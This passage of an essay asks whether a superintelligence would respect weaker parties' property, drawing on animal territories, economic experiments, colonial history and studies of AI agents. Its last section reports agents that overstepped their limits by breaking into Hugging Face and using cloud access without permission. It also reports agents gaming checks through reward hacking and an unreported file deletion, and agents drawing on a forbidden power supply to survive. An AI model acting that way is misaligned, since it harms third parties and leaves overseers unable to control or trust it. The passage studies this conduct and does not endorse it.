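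### When the stronger side sees no claim at all

Each of these boundaries involves two parties that want the same thing and can read each other's signals. A party that isn't competing for the same thing may ignore a territory. For example, a vole marks its territory with scent that other voles respond to, but a weasel hunting voles will cross a dozen such territories in a night, and the scent may help it find the owner.

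Much the same happens when people clear a wood to plant crops. Dozens of birds may hold territories there, with boundaries that took weeks to establish. The people clearing it haven't tested the birds' strength, and most don't know the boundaries exist. C and K are zero because the birds can't slow the clearing. V doesn't include their territories as such, since the farmer wants the soil.

When birds do get protection, it comes from other people. Many countries have laws against destroying occupied nests, and a builder who waits until the chicks have flown may be trying to avoid a fine. The birds had no part in making these laws, and would lose the protection if people stopped caring about them, no matter how well the birds defended their territories.

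This is a serious difficulty for the convention view, and Hume recognised it when he imagined creatures too weak to resist people. The warbler case also shows that the stronger side may break a boundary without noticing it, which Hume didn't consider. Ignorance is a less likely problem for an AI trained on human writing, since it would know what people claim to own. But it might see no more reason to respect those claims than a farmer sees to stop at the edge of a warbler's territory.

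### Wolves among monkeys

The Ethiopian wolves that leave young gelada monkeys alone seem to be an exception. A wolf could kill a young gelada, and it doesn't share a convention with the group that might restrain it, as a rival gelada might. Yet wolves walk through herds of hundreds of grazing geladas, sometimes within a metre or two of them, and the two species largely ignore each other. But the geladas run for the cliffs when they see feral dogs.

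To find the reason, Vivek Venkataraman and other primatologists followed wolves as they hunted rodents, and published their results in 2015. The wolves caught a rodent in 67 per cent of their attempts among the geladas, but in only 25 per cent on their own. Perhaps the grazing monkeys flush the rodents out or distract them from the wolf.

Rodents are very important to Ethiopian wolves. *Competition between sympatric wolf taxa* reports rodents in 93 per cent of Ethiopian wolf droppings, compared with 47 per cent for the African wolf, which also eats livestock, insects and refuse. Because its diet is more varied, the African wolf would lose less if the geladas drove it away.

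Geladas do drive wolves away. The researchers once saw a wolf seize a young gelada. Other monkeys attacked it until it dropped the infant, then chased it off and later kept it from coming back. A made-up example shows how much food a wolf could lose by being banished. Suppose a wolf tries to catch a rodent ten times a day, and a young gelada is worth 20 rodents to it. The wolf catches 6.7 rodents a day among the geladas and 2.5 alone, so it loses 4.2 a day if banished. After five days, it has lost more than it gained from the kill.

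The wolves' restraint thus depends on L, as in Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade. The geladas may also benefit, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, but this is less certain. Either way, the wolves spare the young monkeys because the wolves themselves benefit.

The case is weaker evidence about superintelligence than it first appears. A wolf can kill an infant gelada, but it can't fight off a herd, so the geladas can punish it. The wolf also needs the geladas to catch so many rodents. And it spares only the animals that help it hunt, while it digs rodents out of their burrows in the same meadow.

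Where the gap in power is much larger, usefulness can keep a species alive without protecting its boundaries. People could exterminate honeybees, but they look after them because bees pollinate crops and make honey. Beekeepers still open the hives, take the honey, replace the queens and truck the colonies from farm to farm. The bees do well by some measures, but nothing they have is safe from the beekeeper. Thompson's patient monopolist would treat people similarly.

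### Foresight and bargaining

Animals can respond to the consequences of breaking a boundary without understanding them. Natural selection favours rules that helped animals survive and reproduce over many generations, and each animal also learns from what has already happened to it. Neither process prepares an animal for a situation that has never come up. The first meeting between humans and a superintelligence would be such a situation, so both sides would have to reason about it in advance.

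Foresight could make an AI safer or more dangerous. Without ever having robbed anyone, it might see that doing so would frighten its trading partners, whereas a wolf may have to be chased off before it learns not to attack geladas. But it might also see that people who are harmless today could build a rival in ten years, and attack them now. It could also look for a substitute for whatever people provide, for example by designing robots to replace the human technicians it depended on. A wolf goes on needing geladas because it can't build a better way to catch rodents.

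Animals can't bargain over terms either. They can show how strong they are, and a neighbour can learn where a territory ends. But the weakened groups around Ngogo had no way to offer fruit from their northeastern forest in return for an end to the killings. Some animal boundaries may have failed only because the two sides couldn't make a deal that would have suited both.

In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the researcher Katja Grace notes that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, and people could pay them in food. She thinks the main obstacle is that nobody can explain the job to an ant or agree on a price. People and AIs can talk to each other, so they could find bargains that no two animal species could. That removes one reason why the strong ignore the weak. But talking wouldn't help people who had nothing an AI wanted to buy, and it wouldn't make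 an AI keep a promise once it no longer had to.

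## Whom do people include when they respect property?

People can negotiate, plan and write treaties, so they provide a kind of evidence that wolves and warblers don't. Guive, Yudkowsky and Soares all think property could be secure within a group of AIs, but they disagree about weaker outsiders. Guive expects AIs to respect outsiders' property too, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to honour only one another's claims. The relevant test is therefore how groups that respect property among their own members treat weaker outsiders.

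### Property without police

In laboratory economies, strangers sometimes come to respect each other's goods even when theft costs the thief nothing. The economists Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson ran the first of these experiments for *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010). In each session, eight participants produced two fictitious goods, red and blue. An earlier version of the software had kept participants from interfering with what others produced and consumed, but the new version removed that protection.

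Respect for property emerged in some groups but not in others. Where it did, people organised themselves, worked out what they could gain by trading, and persuaded each other that everyone would do better without theft. Giving people private ways to protect their goods made results worse on average.

Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, compared people with simple software agents that returned favours and kept any small change in behaviour that raised their earnings. The agents behaved much like people as long as the rules protected property, so Kimbrough used them to predict what people would do when theft was free. The prediction failed because participants in five of the six sessions developed a convention that the agents couldn't use. In this "mutual taking", partners took goods from each other by consent, and this trade crowded out theft.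 Once Kimbrough made the convention available to the agents, they adopted it and again behaved like people.

This is good evidence for the convention view, since the agents had no morals and hardly any foresight. But mutual taking is a form of trade, and an agent that produced nothing would have had nothing for a partner to take in return.

Wilson (2015) draws a different lesson from these experiments in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*. He argues that a rule of property grows out of what people already regard as right. A thug who snatches a bag gains the ability to use it, but nobody would say he has a right to it. People can agree that he did wrong only if they share a practice, and sharing it makes them a "we". If Wilson is correct, a person's goods are safe only among people who include that person in their "we".

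DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, ran an experiment without production or trade. Ten participants controlled avatars in a virtual landscape, where they could gather food worth real money and fight each other for it. When the food grew in patches, the avatar that reached a patch first was more likely to win it. When the food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and arriving first gave no such advantage. As in the hawk-dove game, people used ownership to settle disputes where fighting would have been costly.

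### When one player is stronger

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, tested how a power gap changes people's willingness to settle. Their 180 participants competed in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency. Both could agree to let a computerised coin flip decide who got it. If either refused, they fought by bidding, and both had to pay their bids. A player's chance of winning was

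p₁ = a₁e₁ / (a₁e₁ + a₂e₂),

where e is the bid and a is the player's strength. With strengths of 4 and 1, self-interested players should each bid 16. The stronger one then wins 80 per cent of the time and expects 80 − 16 = 64, which is better than the 50 he could expect from the coin. With strengths of 1.5 and 1, each should bid 24, and the stronger player expects only 60 − 24 = 36. He should therefore accept the coin. The switch comes when one player is about 2.4 times as strong as the other.

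| | Strengths 1.5 to 1 | Strengths 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger player refused the coin** | 33% | 60% |
| **Weaker player refused the coin** | 13% | 6% |
| **Pair ended up fighting** | 40% | 63% |

The larger power gap led to more fighting, as predicted. But the much stronger players still accepted the coin flip 40 per cent of the time, which cost them about 12 francs on average compared with fighting. Some may have thought a coin flip was fair. Others may have misjudged their chances, since the stronger players refused more often as the rounds went by. Everyone also knew that they would switch roles halfway through the session, and the computer made the result of the coin flip binding, but humans facing a superintelligence could not rely on either of these conditions.

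A biased coin could, in theory, keep the peace at any power gap. If one side is r times as strong as the other, it expects a share r²/(r + 1)² of the prize from fighting, and the weaker side expects 1/(r + 1)². Any division that gives each at least that much is better for both than a fight:

| Stronger side's advantage | Least the weaker side would accept | Most the stronger side would concede |
|---|---|---|
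| 1.5 to 1 | 16% | 64% |
| 4 to 1 | 4% | 36% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.01% | 2% |

Weaker people may also settle for less than they need to. *Territory in the state of nature* (Adamson and Wilson, 2024) had participants choose territories when some participants were better than others at seizing resources. When resources were unevenly spread, weaker players chose ranges that were engulfed by stronger players' ranges even more than the theory predicted. When players were equally strong and resources were evenly spread, they kept more clearly apart than predicted.

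### Strangers in Benin

These experiments created groups in a laboratory. *Strangers' property* (Fabbri, Dari-Mattiacci and Rizzolli, 2024) studied how people in Benin treat real outsiders, using a public lottery to isolate the effect of law. In 2010 and 2011 the government surveyed land and registered titles in 294 villages that had won the lottery. Another 282 villages lost the lottery and kept their customary land rights.

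Ten years later, the researchers visited 32 of these villages and gave 575 people the chance to take money from someone else. The other person had ten tokens, worth about 85 cents in all, and the participant could take any number of them in private. The victim couldn't resist or find out who had taken the tokens. Each participant decided once about an unnamed person from their own village and once about an unnamed person from another village.

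| Average number of tokens taken | From a fellow villager | From a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| **Villages without land titles** | 3.76 | 4.96 |
| **Villages with land titles** | 3.34 | 4.36 |

People in villages with titles took about 12 per cent less from strangers, although the land reform had nothing to do with tokens and no court would hear of the theft. The effect was strongest among people who owned land under the scheme, had higher incomes or lived near a paved road, and so could make some use of a court. Titles therefore seem to have changed how people thought about other people's things. Fabbri and colleagues couldn't establish how titles did this, since people in the two sets of villages were about equally honest and generous in other games.

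The reform made strangers safer but didn't remove the preference for locals. With or without titles, people took roughly one token more from strangers than from locals, and the small difference between the two gaps could easily be chance.

A much smaller difference than nationality also produced this preference. Kimbrough and Wilson (2013), in *Insiders, Outsiders, and the Adaptability of Informal Rules to Ecological Shocks*, found that placing participants in different parts of a virtual world created "tribal sentiments", which made it harder for groups to adapt their informal property rules when conditions changed.

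### Tasmania

In some historical cases, the power gap was much larger and the stronger group had much more to gain. Guive considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case in which a stronger group gained by taking everything. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and he says its small population had lost many of its tools and skills. He thinks the British couldn't negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

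When the British arrived in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. The number of colonists grew from about 2,000 in 1817 to about 24,000 in 1830, and their sheep spread across the hunting grounds. The fighting that followed, known as the Black War, killed more than 200 colonists and perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. *The Black War* (2014), by the historian Nicholas Clements, describes Aboriginal fighters attacking mostly by day and colonists mostly by night. The weaker side could do serious harm for several years, but it had little to sell to settlers who wanted the land and already had convicts to work it.

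In principle, colonists and Aboriginal people were under a common authority. Governor George Arthur distributed painted boards showing that a white man would be hanged for killing a black man, and a black man for killing a white man. In practice, the courts hanged Aboriginal men for killing colonists but never hanged a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. In 1830 Arthur sent about 2,200 men in a long line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people, and the men captured two.

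Negotiation finally emptied the land. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled the island with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the survivors to leave. The government settled them on Flinders Island, where disease killed many of them. In 1846 eight of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, insisting that nobody had captured them and that they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur. The historian Henry Reynolds, in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), took this claim seriously and argued that the war had ended in something close to a treaty. Other historians doubt that Robinson's promises amounted to one.

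If Reynolds is right, Guive has misidentified what the Tasmanians lacked. They found someone to talk to and made a bargain, but once they had left, they had no way to make the British keep it. Guive's explanation also fits poorly with the timing, because chiefs and shared property law were absent in both 1810 and 1830, while the number of people and the demand for land had changed.

### The Cherokee

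The Cherokee, who lived in Georgia and neighbouring states, had a government and treaties with the United States going back to 1785. The treaty of 1791 guaranteed them the land they had not given up. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution and a newspaper, and many ran farms like those of their white neighbours.

Guive contrasts two American policies toward native tribes. By his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to adopt modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson broke the agreements and took nearly all of it. Guive blames racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out, and he thinks the decision hurt Americans badly because tribes further west stopped trusting American offers. He therefore doesn't count it as rational robbery.

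The historical record supports part of this. Resistance made removal harder for the United States, whose war against the Seminoles of Florida lasted from 1835 to 1842 and killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But the United States went on to ratify more than a hundred further treaties with Native nations before Congress ended the practice in 1871. Tribes that had good reason to distrust its promises often negotiated anyway, because their alternatives were worse. In *Unworthy Republic* (2020), the historian Claudio Saunt also stresses how much planters and investors expected to earn from the land, much of it suited to cotton.

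Jefferson's and Jackson's policies were also less separate than Guive suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would buy out Native land claims within the state. A year later, Jefferson wrote privately that he hoped influential Native leaders would run up debts at government trading posts and pay them off with land. He added that if a tribe went to war, the United States should seize all its land and drive its people across the Mississippi.

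The government's inability to police settlers is an even weaker explanation. In 1830 Jackson, at Georgia's request, withdrew the federal troops who had been keeping intruders off Cherokee goldfields. In 1838 the government sent about 7,000 soldiers to remove the Cherokee.

Georgia extended its laws over Cherokee territory and barred the Cherokee from testifying against white people. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and the state gave Cherokee farms to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed away the eastern lands for $5 million, over the protests of most Cherokee. The army removed about 16,000 people, and perhaps 4,000 died.

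In 1814 Cherokee warriors helped Jackson win the battle of Horseshoe Bend. The British and Spanish were still competing for influence in the region, so southeastern tribes were valuable allies and dangerous enemies. By 1830 the treaties had not changed, but both rivals had gone, and about 13 million Americans faced fewer than 20,000 eastern Cherokee.

### The princes of British India

India is Guive's main example of conquerors leaving much of the old property in place. Some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948, after the British had left. More than 500 princely states covered about two fifths of the subcontinent.

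No Indian prince could have defeated Britain alone, but Britain needed Indians to run India. Just before the rebellion of 1857, its forces there included about five Indian soldiers for every European. Local rulers also kept order and collected taxes at little expense to the British. In the AXRP interview, Guive says Spain made the Aztec royal family nobles for the same reason. He also tells of an adviser who talked the Mongols out of turning northern China into pasture by pointing out that they could tax it.

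The British did not always show the princes such restraint, however. Between 1848 and 1854 the East India Company, which then governed British India, took over Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur by refusing to recognise their rulers' adopted heirs. In 1856 it annexed Awadh, an old treaty ally where it recruited many of its soldiers. The British evidently believed they could collect taxes and recruit soldiers there without keeping the king.

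The rebellion changed their minds. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the rights of the princes, and her viceroy, Lord Canning, soon agreed to recognise adopted heirs. He described the loyal states as "breakwaters" against the storm. In Awadh he first declared nearly all the landlords' estates forfeit, then gave most of them back to those who submitted. Thomas Metcalf's history *The Aftermath of Revolt* (1964) traces how the British came to treat princes and landlords as allies. The princes lost control of foreign policy and much of their independence, but they kept their palaces, titles and incomes.

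### Usefulness or membership?

Strong groups may have spared people either because those people were useful or could fight back, or because they belonged to the same legal order.

| | Power gap | What the weaker side could offer or inflict | Common authority | What the stronger side took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasmania, about 1830** | 24,000 colonists, a few hundred Aboriginal people | Raids, but little that settlers wanted to buy | British law, on paper | The whole country |
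| **Cherokee, 1830s** | About 13 million to under 20,000 | Trade, and military help no longer needed | Treaties and federal courts | Nearly all the eastern land |
| **Indian princes, after 1858** | An empire against hundreds of separate rulers | Soldiers, taxes, local order, and the risk of another revolt | The British Crown | Independence, but not most private wealth |

Changes over time are more informative than the comparison between countries. The Cherokee lost protection as their military value fell, even though their treaties remained in force. The Company first respected Awadh and later annexed it, with the treaty in place both times. The princes' position improved after a rebellion showed how dangerous it was to dispossess people like them. In each case, treatment changed after a change in power or usefulness, or in the stronger side's beliefs about either.

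This happened to the princes again after independence. They had given up their states to the new Indian republic in return for pensions, which the constitution guaranteed. In 1971, when the government no longer needed their cooperation, parliament amended the constitution to abolish the pensions.

Membership still had some effect of its own. The lottery in Benin changed people's legal position without making strangers any more useful or dangerous, and people took less. Several hundred Cherokee in North Carolina also escaped removal, partly because they had left the Cherokee Nation and lived on private land under state law. It also helped that few white farmers wanted their steep mountain land. A white merchant held much of it in his own name because the Cherokees' right to own it was uncertain.

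People can also live under a law that doesn't recognize them as owners. Enslaved Americans spent their whole lives under the same courts as their masters, and their work was extremely valuable, but the law treated them as property and generally didn't let them own any. Their usefulness gave masters a reason to keep them alive and working but gave no one a reason to pay them.

The Cherokee case is the hardest to reconcile with Guive's argument that robbers fear being robbed next. Georgia confiscated the farms of people who had courts, constitutions and deeds of a kind, and its white citizens entered the lottery for the land without concluding that their own farms were next. They understood the rule as "take from Indians", and it left property among white Georgians as secure as before. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this pattern from AIs, and it appeared in a society of many independent owners,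 after decades of trade and mixed settlement.

The takers' motives belong in V, including prejudice. If settlers valued the land more because it would be white land, then taking it was worth more to them. Guive can reply that Jackson and his voters acted out of prejudice and that an AI pursuing paperclips would have none, but an AI might have preferences just as inconvenient. And if we set aside every robbery as irrational, no historical case could count against the claim that robbery doesn't benefit the robber.

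Even his favourable examples fall short of full respect for property. In the interview he called Jefferson's plan economically rational, though not just. It would have left the tribes with about a tenth of their land after a partly forced sale. He also thinks that if people deny AIs all rights and a war follows, people might end up like the Cherokee, with less than they are owed but still something.

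### Advantages the weaker humans had

Both sides in all these cases were human, which probably helped the weaker side. The princes could offer Britain soldiers because Indian soldiers could do the same job as British ones, and Britain had no cheaper source. Tasmania's settlers did not need Aboriginal workers because they had convicts. An AI that could build its own workers would likewise not need human ones.

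The stronger and weaker sides also needed much the same things to live. Georgia behaved badly, but it didn't want to remove the air or the sunlight, and the land west of the Mississippi could still support people. An AI might use the world in ways that left nowhere habitable for the people it displaced.

Sympathy also made a difference. In Benin, the participant was certain to succeed and faced no cost or penalty, so an entirely selfish person would have taken all ten tokens. On average, people left strangers more than five. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by 102 votes to 97, after church groups and others campaigned against it. If three members had changed sides, the bill would have failed. The 97 members who voted against it belonged to the stronger side and had little to fear from the Cherokee. Thompson's superintelligence gives human welfare no weight, so it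 would have no such opposition to overcome.

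## What do present AI agents do at other parties' boundaries?

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They now share budgets, calendars and computers with people and with one another, and they can often cross boundaries that others want respected, for example by cancelling another user's job to make room for their own. Most run on language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing before their developers train them further. These agents are far weaker than a superintelligence, but they are the only AI systems whose behaviour at boundaries anyone can observe.

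### Agreeing on a name

If the convention view is right, agents should be able to settle on a common rule with nobody in charge. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. A program paired agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

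With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Like the simple learners in Foley's simulations, the agents mostly repeated what had worked. They nearly always kept a letter after a match and switched after a failure. Groups also tended to favour particular letters, even where a single agent had no preference at the start. So even if the Bourgeois and reversed rules were equally stable among AIs, one might be more likely to arise, and testing a single agent might not reveal which rule a group would adopt.

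Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the same alternative letter. With enough of them, the whole group switched to that letter. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent with one model to 67 per cent with another, and also depended on which letter the group had started with.

A rule about ownership could break down for similar reasons. Suppose everyone follows the Bourgeois rule except some intruders that always fight. With V = 2 and C = 6, an owner that stands its ground averages 2 against an ordinary intruder and −2 against one that always fights. An owner that never fights averages 1 against the ordinary intruder and 0 against the other. Standing its ground is therefore better for an owner only while fewer than a third of intruders always fight.

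Agreeing on a letter is much easier than respecting an owner, though. An agent in the naming game does equally well with any letter that the others use, whereas the Bourgeois rule gives one side the prize and the other side nothing. (The models were also early ones, from 2023 and 2024.)

### Sharing something scarce

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closer to a contest over resources. Nine agents running on the same model each chose between two options, and more of them succeeded if they didn't all choose the same one. But the agents had the same information, so they tended to make the same choice. The researchers then gave them numbers that had nothing to do with the task:

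| Average completions per group | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Different numbers helped because they led otherwise identical agents to act differently. The numbers made little or no difference with two other models, Haiku and Luna. They resemble an uncorrelated asymmetry, but no agent could see another's number, so none was giving way to a rival's claim. In 2017, Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind found that much simpler learning agents sometimes came to defend territories against each other.

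Other experiments give agents a shared resource they can deplete, such as the fishery in the GovSim simulation (2024). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models tested in GovSim sustained the resource, mostly because the others couldn't reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), researchers told some agents to be altruistic and others to be selfish. In a harsh environment, groups running on most models collapsed early whichever norm they started with. An agent that cannot foresee a loss will act as if L were zero, whatever its values, so more capable models might show more restraint in these experiments.

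Scarcity seems to weaken restraint, as one would expect from Grafen's argument. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation in which four agents drew power from a shared battery. When it ran out, all four switched to a forbidden supply in the same turn and kept using it until the end. One agent called this ethically questionable but put its survival first. This was a single run, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

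In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents governed a fishery and could vote to expel a member. How readily they did so depended on how scarce food was and on a single sentence in the researchers' framing of the situation. Agents with savings were much less inclined to expel anyone. The desperado account predicts this effect of savings, but nothing in the hawk-dove game predicts that one sentence would matter so much.

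### Other people's jobs, dinners and appointments

These simulations use invented worlds. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses ordinary office and household tasks in which each agent serves a different person. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Any agent could cancel or shrink another's jobs.

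Agents running on Claude Opus 5 never interfered with other people's jobs without consent. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and agents running on the GPT and Qwen models did so 3.9 to 7.1 times. A Claude model judged whether the other side had consented, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human ones. Groups usually got more valuable work done in episodes with interference than in those without. Respecting other people's jobs therefore protected individual users but may have left the group worse off.

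Opus 5 was less careful with people's requests in group food orders and trip bookings than with their jobs. In these tasks, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 72 per cent of the Opus 5 episodes, at least one agent changed the order or booking in a way that went against the request. The rates for the other three models were between 65 and 77 per cent.

Some agents may not have known about the request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received it, but often ordered before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The final order honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the check. Written rules against overriding others helped less.

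A third setting, a fully booked clinic, produced the opposite problem. To see an urgent patient in time, an agent had to rebook somebody else's routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often left the existing booking in place when they should have moved it, and gave the urgent patient a later date. Clearer instructions raised their success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, so how far these agents respected a prior claim depended a good deal on what people had told them to do.

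### Ownership among the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of how they behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

OpenAI had been testing how well agents could exploit flaws in software, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Around 700 later joined the attack.

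Within days, the agents on the board developed conventions that nobody had given them. When there were too many messages to follow, one agent set up a personal inbox, and others copied it. Agents also used words such as "owner", "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other's work.

In one case, one agent's file disappeared, and the owner didn't answer messages. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was allowed to change files there. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The driftwood custom in Yorkshire was much the same, in that a claim lapsed if its holder stayed away too long.

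The conventions sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a hold.

This episode is some of the best evidence that AI agents can develop rules of ownership without a central authority. But the agents were copies of the same or similar models, and most wanted the same thing, so it doesn't show that agents with very different values would do the same. They had also learned about owners and vetoes from human writing, so they were borrowing a human convention more than inventing one.

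### No protection for the outsider

None of these rules protected Hugging Face. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

The agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could trick the scorer. They already had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't using such a check. The prospect of disqualification, which should have encouraged restraint, led the agents to attack a third party in the hope of avoiding it.

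One agent had obtained access to a cloud company's service. It noted that no other agent had placed a hold and that the board didn't prohibit using the access for other purposes, so it considered itself free to see what it could reach. It had not checked whether the company objected. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this behavior from AIs that respect one another's property but not anyone else's.

Cooperation among the agents also made the outsider less safe. METR thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Working together raised w in the restraint inequality. Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest, so loyalty within the group made the attack easier.

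Having little to lose also played a part. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, which they could not complete honestly. Agents that organised risky experiments looked for volunteers with little computing budget left, and pointed out to some that they expected to fail anyway. A test with no impossible tasks might have gone quite differently.

The figure of 90 per cent doesn't describe OpenAI's agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands it had launched never used the board, though many may not have found it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools to read most of the material, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from supposedly secure test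 environments.

### How cheating spreads

Filan worried that one robbery of humans could set off others. Vaid (2026) studied a milder version of this problem in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated as well. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new task with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't seen one.

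Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Agents can therefore pick up rule-breaking from each other, just as Ashery's agents picked up a letter. They might be less ready to copy something more serious than cheating on a test, such as taking someone's land. But catching a cheat didn't stop others from imitating it, which is a problem for Guive's hope that AIs would police one another.

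### What training can change

Models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the company's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
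|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 1.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 8.0% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | 18.6% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

Some of this cheating crosses other parties' boundaries. Faisal describes an agent whose job was to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

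All these models learned from human writing, so exposure to human ideas about property can't explain why one cheats almost eighty times as often as another. Further training by their makers probably explains much of the gap, although differences in ability may matter too. An OpenAI model had the lowest rate, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the tests are different, and OpenAI had not released the main model in the attack.

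Even at a rate as low as 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 in a million runs would involve cheating. A model that does well on one test may do worse on another. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models on cybersecurity tasks and counted it as cheating when a model went beyond the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

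When training produces restraint, that restraint is more like the scruples of Carlsmith's neighbours than like a convention. It could therefore protect people even from an AI with a w of 1, if the training still worked at that level of ability. But a misaligned superintelligence is by definition a system whose training failed in some important way. Low rates of cheating today are therefore a better reason to think people might avoid building one than to think it would spare them.

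Present agents also differ from that hard case in their goals and their power. Most were carrying out tasks people had given them, and even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good score on a test. Hugging Face could still lock them out, and did so on July 13. To test the convention view properly, researchers would have to give agents conflicting goals, make some much stronger than others, and let the stronger ones take what the weaker ones held without penalty. They would also have to use agents that hadn't been trained not to take things, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether a convention or the training had restrained the agents.
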